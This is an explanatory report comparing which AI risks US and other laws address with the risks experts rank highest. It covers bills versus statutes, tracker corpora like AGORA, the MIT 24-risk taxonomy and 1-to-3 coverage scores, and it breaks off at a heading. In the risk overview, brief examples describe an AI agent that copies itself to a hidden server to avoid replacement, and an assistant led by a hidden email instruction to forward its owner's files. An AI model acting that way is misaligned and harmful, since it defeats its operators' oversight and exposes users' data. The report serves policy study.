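# Which AI risks enacted laws address, compared with the risks experts rank highest

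## Bills, laws and kinds of AI risk

Laws written specifically about artificial intelligence (AI) are recent. US senators first considered bills that mentioned deepfakes in 2018, and state lawmakers introduced their first a year later, according to *Deepfake policy in the United States* on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. A deepfake is an image, recording or video generated or altered with AI to realistically show something that never happened. The European Union enacted its AI Act, which covers many uses of AI, in 2024. Over roughly the same years, researchers listed the ways AI could do harm and began asking experts to rate them. Comparing these ratings with the laws can show whether the laws address the risks that experts consider gravest.

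Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, counted 48 US states with laws on pornographic deepfakes by July 2026. Far fewer have passed laws about AI systems that could escape their developers' control or help someone build a weapon. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states, California, New York and Illinois, with laws that oversee "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. "Dangerous capabilities" ranked highest for expected severity over the next five years, virtually tied with races between developers and with the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The category that includes sexual deepfakes was not in the top five.

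In this example, the size of the gap between lawmakers' priorities and experts' depends on how one defines "law" and "dangerous capabilities", which are both loose terms. Lawmakers may have their priorities wrong, as the example suggests.

### Which documents bind

A bill is a proposal before a legislature. It binds no one unless it becomes law, and most bills don't. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), citing the tracking service MultiState, reported that 1,136 AI-related state bills were introduced in 2025 and 136 of them (12%) became law. Only 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies. A bill can also pass the legislature and still not become law. California's lawmakers passed SB 1047, a demanding bill on frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a lighter successor, SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier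 AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, covers both texts, and a reader who missed the word "vetoed" could easily mistake SB 1047 for California law.

A statute, or "enacted law" in the ordinary sense, is a bill that has completed the legislative process, usually with the signature of a governor or president. It binds people and companies directly, and whoever breaks it may face a fine, a lawsuit or prison. An enacted law is not always enforceable, though. Illinois enacted its frontier AI law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, but it takes effect only on January 1, 2027, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Massachusetts enacted a law on political deepfakes in November 2024 that was set to be repealed in February 2025. California's AB 2839, which restricted deceptive election material, had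 been law for 15 days when a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of it. Mendez made the block permanent in August 2025, on free-speech grounds, and the state appealed, according to Ballotpedia. All three were enacted, but officials could not enforce any of them in July 2026.

Regulations come from government agencies. A legislature passes a statute that hands an agency the power to write detailed rules, and the agency normally publishes a draft and takes public comments before it settles the text. Because the power comes from the legislature, the rules have the force of law, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* explains. SB 53 contains a small example: it lets California's Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations that accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's own. (European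 usage differs. The AI Act is formally a "regulation", but the Union's legislature adopted it, and it works like a statute.)

An executive order is a written directive from a president. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that it has legal effect only where the president draws on a power granted by the Constitution or Congress, and that a later president can generally revoke it. Both limits have mattered for AI. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set out federal policy on safe AI, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Trump administration released another order in June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had raised alarm over its hacking ability, but it created only a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to new models.

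Guidance is an agency's advice about how it interprets the law or intends to act. It does not carry the force of law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), although critics say agencies use it to bind the public in practice without proper accountability. For example, California's education department published AI guidance in September 2023 that school districts were free to ignore. By contrast, Ryan reports that in 2026 Idaho, Maryland, Oklahoma and Virginia enacted statutes requiring districts to adopt AI policies that follow state guidance.

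Voluntary codes have no legal force of their own. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, 20 leading AI companies promised to manage severe risks from their models, but no court can enforce those promises. A company may decline to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but it must still meet the AI Act duties that the code is meant to help with. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that most risk management for advanced AI was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. SB 53 is one example. The major developers already publish safety frameworks by choice, according to its preamble, and the law requires large developers to write one, publish it and comply with it.

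### The kinds of risk

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) reviewed dozens of earlier lists and identified 24 categories of AI risk. Seven broader kinds are enough to compare the risks that laws address with those experts rank highest.

Discrimination is unequal treatment of people by an AI system, often based on race or sex. A hiring program that learns from a firm's past choices may score women lower than equally qualified men. Deepfakes and fraud both rely on deception, which AI makes easier. A caller can use a cloned voice to persuade a grandmother that her grandson needs bail money, or a student can make a fake nude picture of a classmate. Slattery and colleagues place the scam and the picture in one category because in both a person uses AI to gain an advantage over someone or humiliate them.

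Privacy harms arise when an AI system leaks personal details from its training data or infers things people never disclosed, such as a customer's pregnancy from her purchases. Security flaws are weaknesses in the AI system itself. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in an email, and the AI assistant that reads the email then forwards its owner's files. In a bill or policy paper, "AI security" may refer only to attacks on AI systems.

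In misuse for weapons or cyberattacks, AI is instead the attacker's tool. The usual worry is that AI could give an untrained person expert help in making a pathogen. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help of this kind.

Concentration of power happens more slowly, without a single attack. A few firms or governments own the strongest systems, collect most of the gains and come to depend less on everyone else. For example, a state that has automated its police and censors no longer needs the cooperation of the people who used to do those jobs.

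Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily correct or stop it. Suppose a company tells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to keep a service running. The agent finds out that its operators plan to replace it and copies itself to a server they do not know about.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse and loss of control can lead to the same disaster, such as malware shutting down a power grid. In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, while in loss of control, the system pursues something its makers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues make this distinction, listing cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. Slattery and colleagues likewise tag each risk in their database by whether a human or an AI system causes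 it and whether the outcome is intentional.

Legislatures can address the misuse of AI as they have long addressed other misuse, by punishing the person responsible. Under the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), anyone who knowingly publishes a sexual deepfake of an identifiable adult without that person's consent, and who causes or intends harm, faces up to two years in prison. The maximum is three years if the deepfake shows a minor. Online platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A prosecutor has to prove what the defendant knew and did, but does not need to explain how the AI model works. The act uses almost the same wording for authentic intimate images, so whether AI produced the image makes little difference to this offence.

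That method does little against an AI system that escapes control, because there may be no person who intended the harm, and nobody can usefully fine or imprison software. To reduce the risk, a legislature has to put duties on the company that builds or runs the system before anything goes wrong.

SB 53 takes this approach. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is a public collection of more than 1,000 AI laws and related documents at Georgetown University. The act applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

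- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess and reduce these risks. Every developer above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

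Using AI to help make a weapon is plainly misuse, but SB 53 puts the duty on the developer and leaves the person seeking the weapon to criminal law. Legislatures can therefore address misuse by regulating either the user or the company, but for loss of control they can regulate only the company. SB 53's clause on unsupervised crimes could cover either risk, since a thief may have set an agent running and walked away, or the agent may have started stealing without being told to.

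Experts gave dangerous capabilities the highest severity ratings. Saeri and colleagues define these as abilities of an AI system itself, such as deception, weapons design or copying itself, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or misalignment (a system's pursuit of goals that conflict with human ones). They classify harm that requires a human to use the AI as a weapon under weapons and cyberattacks instead, but acknowledge that the two categories overlap and that an AI system that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The high rating for dangerous capabilities therefore can't be read as concern about loss of control alone. Some of the 272 experts may have had terrorists in mind, in which case a statute on biological weapons addresses part of their concern, as SB 53 does.

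### What a sound comparison needs

The figures of 48 states and three states are a poor basis for comparison because a state with one narrow law counts as much as a state with ten. They also leave out the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, the European AI Act and everything agencies have issued. A sound comparison fixes the governments, types of document and cut-off date in advance. Adding failed bills or voluntary codes partway through would turn it into a measure of political attention rather than enacted law.

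The comparison also needs written rules for deciding which risks each law addresses. SB 53 opens with findings that mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but findings impose no duties. If the act had stopped there, one careful reader might have classified it as a law on loss of control and another might not. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a project that scored more than 1,000 AGORA documents from 1 to 3 on each risk. Under the project's rules, a document has good coverage of a risk only if its references to that risk are clear, specific and several sentences long. Readers may disagree with that threshold, but they can apply it themselves and check whether they get the same result.

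The comparison also needs an expert ranking with a stated criterion. Experts can rate how bad a harm would be, how likely it is or how much it worries them personally, and these ratings may put the risks in different orders. Rankings can also depend on the period and the assumptions. The severity ratings in the opening example cover 2025 to 2030 and assume that companies and governments add no further AI-specific safeguards.

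Comparing the laws with the expert ranking requires a single list of risks for both. If lawyers sort statutes into "deepfakes", "bias" and "privacy" while experts rate "misalignment" and "arms races", the results can't be compared directly. The 24 categories of Slattery and colleagues are useful mainly because researchers have applied them both to the AGORA documents and in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. The fit is imperfect. No category is called "loss of control". The nearest is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", while the similar-sounding "Loss of human agency and autonomy" mainly concerns people who hand too many decisions over to machines. SB 53 belongs under several of the 24 categories because it puts three triggers in a single definition.

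## Choosing which laws to count

To compare laws with risk rankings, researchers first need a corpus, the set of legal documents they will analyse. They can build one from scratch, but it is much easier to use an existing collection. If they do, they also adopt its makers' decisions about what an AI law is, whether bills belong on the list, and where one law ends and the next begins. Depending on those decisions, the total for the US states in 2025 can be 1,200 or 100.

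### The main collections

AGORA matters most here because the MIT project that scores legal texts by risk takes its documents from this archive. It collects laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that "directly and substantively" address the development, deployment or use of AI. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* how screeners apply those words. A text that mentions AI only in passing, or only in a bill's opening findings, does not address it substantively. A text need not contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", so a law on driverless cars or synthetic media can qualify. "Directly" rules out most older, general laws. The archive excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but would include a federal rule applying that act to racially discriminatory AI.

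People screen documents for AGORA, a dataset run by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They search official sources, such as Congress.gov and the Federal Register (the US government's daily journal of agency rules), and lists compiled by other groups. When AGORA launched in 2024, one screener decided whether each document belonged, consulting colleagues on hard cases, and the team hoped to move to two screeners. An annotator then reads each included document, usually in segments, and marks which of 77 themes apply. A second annotator reviews the whole document and discusses any disagreements with the first. According to the Observatory's *Documentation*, a language model drafts the summaries, and the dataset flags those that no person has reviewed.

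AGORA opened in July 2024 with 168 fully annotated documents, 140 of which were US federal laws or regulations, or sections of these. By June 2026 it held more than 1,000, including 67 from the previous four months, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026). The team updates the downloadable file monthly and released version 1.30.0 of the *AGORA Dataset* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2026) on June 16, 2026.

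AGORA's coverage is uneven. The archive is meant to include every AI-specific US federal law and regulation, enacted or proposed, since 2020, and every executive order, but staff collect state and foreign documents only as they come across them. California enacted 18 AI laws in 2024, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring California's 2024 AI Bills in AGORA* found only eight of them in the archive. That gap may shrink, because the Center for Security and Emerging Technology has brought in teams from MIT and Carnegie Mellon, alongside its existing partners at Purdue University, to help find and screen documents.

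The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), contains two counts of enacted laws. For the US state count, HAI's researchers searched all 50 legislative websites and kept each bill whose final text includes the phrase "artificial intelligence". They found fewer than 10 laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025. The report's state totals for 2016 to 2025 add up to 416 laws, 62 of them from California, more than double any other state's total. A corpus that covers California poorly therefore misses many of these laws.

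For other countries, Stanford HAI relies on Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation around the world. It records 25 national AI laws in the United States from 2016 to 2025, 17 in South Korea, 10 each in France and Japan, and 9 in Italy. The policy observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists more than 1,000 policy initiatives from 69 countries, but these include strategies and public programmes as well as laws, so the figure can't be used as a count of legislation.

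Several organisations follow only the US states. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state lawmakers and their staff, keeps a database of AI bills. IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, cites the conference's figures for bills focused on the private sector, which rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025. MultiState counts AI-related bills more generally. New York University's Center on Technology Policy publishes a count of enacted laws each December. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) is a half-year update by the center's director.

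### Bills or enacted laws

The 2025 state sessions show how much difference the choice makes. By MultiState's count, which the Institute for Family Studies cites, only 12% of the year's AI-related bills had become law when the firm reported late in 2025. Brennen's dates show that the cutoff date also matters. By the Center's count, 39 states had enacted 121 AI laws by July 1, 2025, and 46 states had enacted 159 by the end of December. A count that stopped on July 1 would have missed 38 laws, nearly a quarter of the year's total. California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29 and several more AI bills in October.

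The success rate, the number of laws enacted in a year divided by the number of bills introduced, is only approximate because the two counts can cover different bills. Most states hold two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, and lawmakers can carry many bills over from one year to the next. A bill introduced in 2025 may therefore become law in 2026 and count toward that year's laws but not its new bills. In 2024 MultiState tracked over 600 bills and nearly 100 laws, or roughly one law for every six bills. The share fell in 2025 although the number of laws rose, because the number of bills about doubled.

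The ratio of laws to bills is even less reliable for an unfinished year. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that represents startups, reports more than 1,500 AI-related bills in 45 states in the 2026 session. Brennen counts 109 AI laws by July 1, which gives a ratio of about 7%, but ten of the states that had not yet passed an AI law were still in session, including California.

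Counting bills as well as enacted laws would show what lawmakers worry about before anything passes, and would provide more text on subjects where few laws exist. State legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots (programs that act as a friend or partner) in the first half of 2026 and enacted 14. Someone studying which ideas are spreading would learn more from the bills than from the laws. But introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort, and the same proposal may appear several times, in both chambers and in many states.

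People also use bill counts in political arguments. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, cited 1,200 state bills in 2026 while arguing that the fifty states were all regulating AI differently and that a national rule should replace state rules. The Institute for Family Studies replied that few of the previous year's bills had become law.

AGORA holds both proposed and enacted documents. In a note on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the project's team warns that the roughly 1,000 documents are predominantly proposed texts from the United States. Because its 684 federal documents include both bills and laws, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* treats its results as a measure of "documentary attention". Users can filter the archive by status, which is "proposed", "enacted" or "defunct". "Enacted" in AGORA means officially approved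 and final, so it covers executive orders as well as statutes. A researcher who wants only binding legislation must also filter by issuing body.

### What makes a law an AI law

AI has no single agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Congress has adopted one that covers any machine-based system able to make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for goals that people set, which includes software much simpler than a chatbot. Trackers have to decide for themselves which laws to count, and most do so by subject or keyword.

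Stanford HAI's keyword rule is easy to repeat and requires no judgment from the screener, but HAI's researchers say it probably captures only part of state policy. Their tracker shows no AI law in Missouri or Rhode Island through 2025. Yet Ryan's count for Ballotpedia found that 49 states had passed a deepfake law by July 2026, so at least one of these two states had one by then. Either that state passed its law in 2026 or the law does not contain the keyword phrase. AGORA's test of subject matter would include a deepfake law however legislators worded it, but it requires a person to judge what is "substantive".

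Selecting laws by judgment can also let in texts that few readers would call AI laws. One document in the archive is a section of a 2021 defence act that lets the Pentagon make grants for teaching cadets in the Junior Reserve Officers' Training Corps, a programme for school students. The act lists 12 subjects, including AI and machine learning.

Some trackers deliberately leave out whole fields. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, which excludes hundreds of others. Brennen counts data-center laws separately from AI laws. States enacted 37 data-center laws in 2025, and including them would raise the total from 159 to 196. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa's *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (2026) gives a lower figure of roughly 100 laws in 38 states. Its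 number of states is close to Brennen's for July 1 and well below the 46 at year's end, so its source probably stopped counting in midsummer.

The table sets out these totals, all for US states in 2025.

| Source | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen | not given | 159 | AI laws, without data-center laws |
| Stanford HAI | not given | 150 | Enacted texts containing "artificial intelligence" |
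| Institute for Family Studies, citing MultiState | 1,136 | 136 | AI-related bills, as reported late in 2025 |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | more than 1,000 | about 100 | AI-related bills |
| IAPP, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures | 589 | not given | Bills focused on the private sector |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | not given | Bills that could affect private-sector AI |

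The counts of laws differ less than the counts of bills, and three of the four fall between 136 and 159. Trackers with similar totals may still list different laws, so their entries have to be compared too. The totals differ more over longer periods. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), a law firm's tracker, listed a little over 160 state AI laws from all years, while Stanford HAI's data had 416. A law firm has reason to select the laws its clients must follow, which may explain much of the difference.

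None of these collections includes the general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. Fraud statutes apply to a company that uses AI to defraud customers, civil rights law to a biased hiring program, securities law to a trading system, and tort law (the rules on compensating people for injuries) to a robot that hurts someone. AGORA leaves such laws out because the category has no clear boundary and lawyers may dispute whether any one of them applies. It acknowledges that the archive therefore can't replace a close study of the rules in a particular place or industry.

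Counting only AI-specific laws makes familiar risks such as fraud look more neglected than they are, but it misses much less of the law on loss of control. Fraud, discrimination and theft were illegal long before AI, and statutes against biological weapons also fall outside such a count. Loss of control has no comparable body of older law. Tort law might make a developer pay after an accident, but general laws rarely require anyone to test beforehand whether a system can evade its operators. A researcher could correct for this by choosing one risk, such as fraud, and tracing every statute that applies to it, though doing the same for all 24 categories in the MIT taxonomy would be a very large task.

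### Whole acts or single provisions

Congress often legislates by attaching provisions to a large bill that has to pass. Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has taken place inside the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). AGORA's staff split such packages into one document for each distinct AI provision, and the Emerging Technology Observatory lists 37 from the 1,259-page act of December 2025 alone. Under Stanford HAI's method, a package with many AI provisions counts once.

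Counting pieces of a law separately can greatly raise the total. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* analysed 147 documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, but they came from only 24 acts. Of these documents, 111 were pieces of five defence authorization acts, and the other 36 came from 19 ordinary laws.

Whether a study counts documents or acts also changes what Congress's priorities appear to be. Defence acts supply 76% of the documents but make up only 21% of the acts (5 of 24). If the first figure were reported as a share of AI laws, Congress would appear to legislate on AI mainly through defence acts, while the second figure shows a much more varied record. Both calculations are valid, but readers need to know which one a study used.

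Splitting acts into separate provisions suits research on content because coders can attach each risk to the text that deals with it. If a coder treats a 1,259-page act as one document, the act will "mention" dozens of risks, and a clause on drones will carry the same weight as a clause on cyberattacks. But splitting makes the units very unequal. A simple percentage gives equal weight to the whole of California's SB 53 and to a section requiring the Coast Guard to assess unmanned boats regularly, because each is one AGORA document.

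Counting whole acts risks double counting, because legislatures return to the same law. Colorado enacted a broad law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, postponed its main deadlines in 2025 and scaled it back in 2026. A tally of enactments could record these as three AI laws, though companies face one set of duties. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, passed the legislature under one bill number, and Orrick's tracker listed it with amendments expected through another. To avoid this, a researcher can merge amendments into the law they change and record only the version in force on the cut-off date.

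### Dates and countries

The end date usually matters more than the start date. In Stanford HAI's data, moving the start from 2016 to 2020 would remove few state laws, since states passed fewer than 10 in 2020. Ending in 2024 instead of 2025 would remove 150 of the 416 state laws, or 36%. The end date matters even more for subjects with few laws. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* uses a copy of AGORA from March 23, 2026. Illinois enacted its frontier AI law in July, so that copy could contain at most two of the three state frontier AI laws.

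A fixed end date also determines which laws count as still in force. Massachusetts's law on political deepfakes would count in a corpus that closed in December 2024 but, if its scheduled repeal went ahead, not in a list of laws in force a few months later. A study of what the law requires now has to exclude expired and repealed laws, while a study of how lawmakers' interests have changed would keep them.

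Comparing countries raises a harder problem, since governments make rules through different institutions. Stanford HAI's chart of Digital Policy Alert's national totals shows one AI law in China, but Chinese regulators have also issued binding rules, including one in March 2025 that requires labels on AI-generated content. The chart has no entry for the European Union, although the AI Act binds companies in France, Germany and Italy. The American total of 25 leaves out state laws and agency rules, and Stanford HAI separately counts 58 federal regulations related to AI in 2025 alone. Counting only acts of national legislatures applies the same standard to every country but misses much of the binding law in China, the European Union and the United States.

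Language also limits which laws a study can count. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that AGORA concentrates on English-language documents, and most of its Chinese material depends on someone first translating it. A study of one country avoids these problems and can come close to a complete list, but its results apply only to that country. Adding a few foreign laws to an American corpus does not make it international, and it can mislead, because researchers abroad tend to translate the famous ones.

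### Signs of an unsuitable count

The clearest warning sign in a count of laws is the lack of a written rule for inclusion. Arnold and colleagues complained that earlier trackers tended to omit their criteria and that many seemed poorly maintained. Without the criteria, a reader can't tell whether a rising count reflects more laws or more thorough tracking. Changes in method cause the same problem. Stanford HAI cautions that its latest international figures may differ from those in the 2025 edition for this reason, so combining the two series could be misleading.

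A suspiciously high count of federal "laws" is often a count of sections. The companion piece to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* calls its 147 documents "AI-related laws" and "enactments", although the first article explains where they came from. Digital Policy Alert found 25 American AI laws in a decade, so the higher figure is worth checking.

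Wording can also mislead. "AI legislation" may refer to bills rather than enacted laws, and "this year" may cover only January to June. Claims about how "the world" regulates AI are especially suspect if the documents came from AGORA, because most of its documents are American. Readers can learn little from a percentage of "documents" until they know how many were bills and how many were fragments of one act.

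The most useful check on a corpus of laws is to look up several that it must contain to answer the question, which takes a few minutes. For catastrophic risk in the US states, after July 2026, those are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If one or two are missing, a finding that the states have barely addressed the subject may partly result from how the laws were collected.

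## Sorting legal text into kinds of risk

After choosing a corpus, researchers decide which risks each document addresses. In this step, called coding, a person or a language model reads the text and assigns it to categories using a codebook of written rules on what belongs in each. Depending on those rules, California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, can count as a law about harmful content, emotional dependence, or both. Careful coders can also disagree on whether a federal law on training procurement officials addresses any AI risk.

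### The MIT list of 24 risks

Slattery and colleagues built the MIT risk taxonomy from existing classifications of AI risks. They found 17,288 unique records through database searches in April 2024, citation searches and experts' suggestions. Two screeners reviewed titles and abstracts with software that learned from their choices, and they stopped after 7,945 records because they were no longer finding relevant papers. They kept 43 documents. Experts later recommended 122 more, of which 31 qualified, for a total of 74. Each document had to propose its own classification of AI risks across industries or places, so papers on a single risk or sector didn't qualify. The 74 documents named 1,725 risks.

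To sort these risks, the team started from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which had six groups. When risks did not fit, the team changed the taxonomy and tried again. Many of the risks that did not fit concerned failures of AI systems themselves, and these became a seventh group. Others concerned attacks on AI systems, races between developers and weak governance, and the team added categories for these within the existing groups. The final version has 24 categories and covers 1,506 of the 1,725 risks (87%). The rest were too vague to place or did not meet the team's definition of a risk.

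| Group | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | AI treats or portrays people unfairly, often because of race or gender |
| | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | AI gives users harmful, abusive or unsafe material, including dangerous advice |
| | 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | A system works worse for some groups because of its design or training data |
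| 2. Privacy and security | 2.1 Compromise of privacy | AI leaks personal data or infers private facts without consent |
| | 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Attackers exploit weaknesses in AI software or hardware |
| 3. Misinformation | 3.1 False or misleading information | AI spreads errors by accident and people believe them |
| | 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem | Personalized AI content leaves people without a shared view of the facts |
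| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | People use AI for mass propaganda, censorship or spying |
| | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | People use AI to make malware or weapons, or to cause mass harm |
| | 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | People use AI to cheat, blackmail or humiliate others |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Users trust AI too much or come to depend on it |
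| | 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | People hand key decisions to AI, or AI reduces their control over their lives |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6.1 Power centralization | A few firms or governments gain most of the power and benefits |
| | 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Automation removes jobs, worsens work or widens inequality |
| | 6.3 Devaluation of human effort | AI output undercuts the value of creative and skilled work |
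| | 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Developers or states race one another and release unsafe systems |
| | 6.5 Governance failure | Rules and oversight fail to keep up with AI |
| | 6.6 Environmental harm | Data centers and hardware use energy and materials and cause emissions |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | A system acts against human goals or ethical standards |
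| | 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | A system has abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm |
| | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | A system fails or makes errors, especially in unfamiliar conditions |
| | 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | People can't explain or check how a system reaches its decisions |
| | 7.5 AI welfare and rights | People may mistreat AI systems that could be sentient |
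| | 7.6 Multi-agent risks | AI systems collude, conflict or set off failures in one another |

The list is much broader than most of its sources, which covered eight of the 24 categories on average. That makes it good for finding gaps, since a coder can record that a law neglects a risk only if the risk is on the list. But the groups differ in size, so an average across all 24 categories gives AI system safety, which has six categories, three times the weight of privacy and security, which has two.

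The table uses the published article's numbers, in which weapons is 4.2 and fraud is 4.3. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* reverses the two. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* uses the website's numbers, but an appendix swaps the two categories' definitions. Anyone combining figures from these sources should match categories by name, not number.

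Many risks could go in more than one category. Slattery and colleagues placed each one where it fitted best, with one person deciding and raising some cases with the team. They acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users would sort new risks the same way. They generally put autonomous weapons in the category for weapons and cyberattacks, because people decide to use them, although such weapons can also malfunction and cause unintended harm. A coder who follows this will file a military rule on human control of autonomous weapons under misuse rather than loss of control.

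The same word can also refer to different risks. "Privacy" may mean that a model should not reveal its training data, or that a government should not watch its citizens. The first belongs under 2.1 and the second usually under 4.1, so a coder who sorts laws by the word "privacy" will misclassify some of them.

### AGORA's tags and other schemes

According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), AGORA's annotators use their own tags, which fall into five groups: risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance and areas of application. If a law required hospitals to test diagnostic software, an annotator could record unreliable software as a risk factor, injury to patients as a harm and testing as a governance strategy. A coder using the MIT taxonomy would most likely record only "lack of capability or robustness". The taxonomy has no category for testing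 because it lists problems, not remedies.

The MIT taxonomy also mixes causes with outcomes. For example, it lists a race between developers, which makes accidents more likely, alongside environmental harm, which is an outcome. AGORA's tags separate the two and are better for studying how legislatures respond to AI, but the MIT categories are better for comparing laws with experts' priorities because experts have rated the same 24 risks.

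AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* has nine tags for governance strategies and one for compliance incentives, all awaiting review by a second editor. A separate AGORA entry, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), opens with the same provisions, so a researcher should check that the corpus does not include the law twice.

Other databases don't sort by risk. Digital Policy Alert's *California State Legislature adopted Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code* files SB 243 under consumer protection, as a rule on fair marketing and advertising. That label is sensible for a lawyer but doesn't show which AI risk the law reduces. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) score proposals by how strongly each emphasizes five policy goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust,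 and industrial policy. They argue that every such scheme contains value judgments, which its makers should state. The MIT taxonomy contains some too, such as the decision to include a category for the welfare of AI systems, which only 3% of the earlier lists mentioned.

### Scores from 1 to 3

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET apply the taxonomy to the documents in AGORA. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, reported a pilot in October 2025, and the team published an update the following April. In the updated project, each document receives 24 scores, one for each risk:

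- 1 (no coverage) means the document does not mention the risk.
- 2 (minimal coverage) means it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences and sets out no specific measures.
- 3 (good coverage) means it describes measures against the risk with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

Every document has a score for every risk, so a law can count under several risks, and the shares for the 24 risks need not add up to 100%. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* turns the scores into two measures. Breadth is the share of all documents that score 2 or 3 on a risk, and depth is the share of those documents that score 3.

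Coders should give a 2 or 3 only if the document addresses the risk itself. This rule matters most for "governance failure", because nearly every AI law sets up some form of oversight and would otherwise count as covering that category. A document that creates an oversight board scores 1 unless it also describes how oversight might fail. The language model that codes the project's documents does not always make this distinction, and tends to treat general phrases such as "risk management" as coverage of governance failure.

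The scale used to have five points. The team switched to three because they were more reliable, according to the newsletter Learn By Doing With Steven, which summarized the April 2026 update in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The team also rewrote the model's instructions to make it less overconfident. A three-point scale gives coders fewer borderline choices, but each point covers a wider range of texts.

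The three-point scale still leaves some texts hard to score because it combines length with specificity. A one-sentence statute forbidding any AI system to launch a nuclear weapon contains a specific measure, so it does not fit the description of a 2, but it is far shorter than the paragraph typical of a 3. A long report that describes the danger and proposes nothing has the length of a 3 but no specific measure. For a study of legal duties, the sensible rule is to ignore length and score the measure, because otherwise the short ban could score lower than a page of loosely drafted advice.

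### Whether a duty binds

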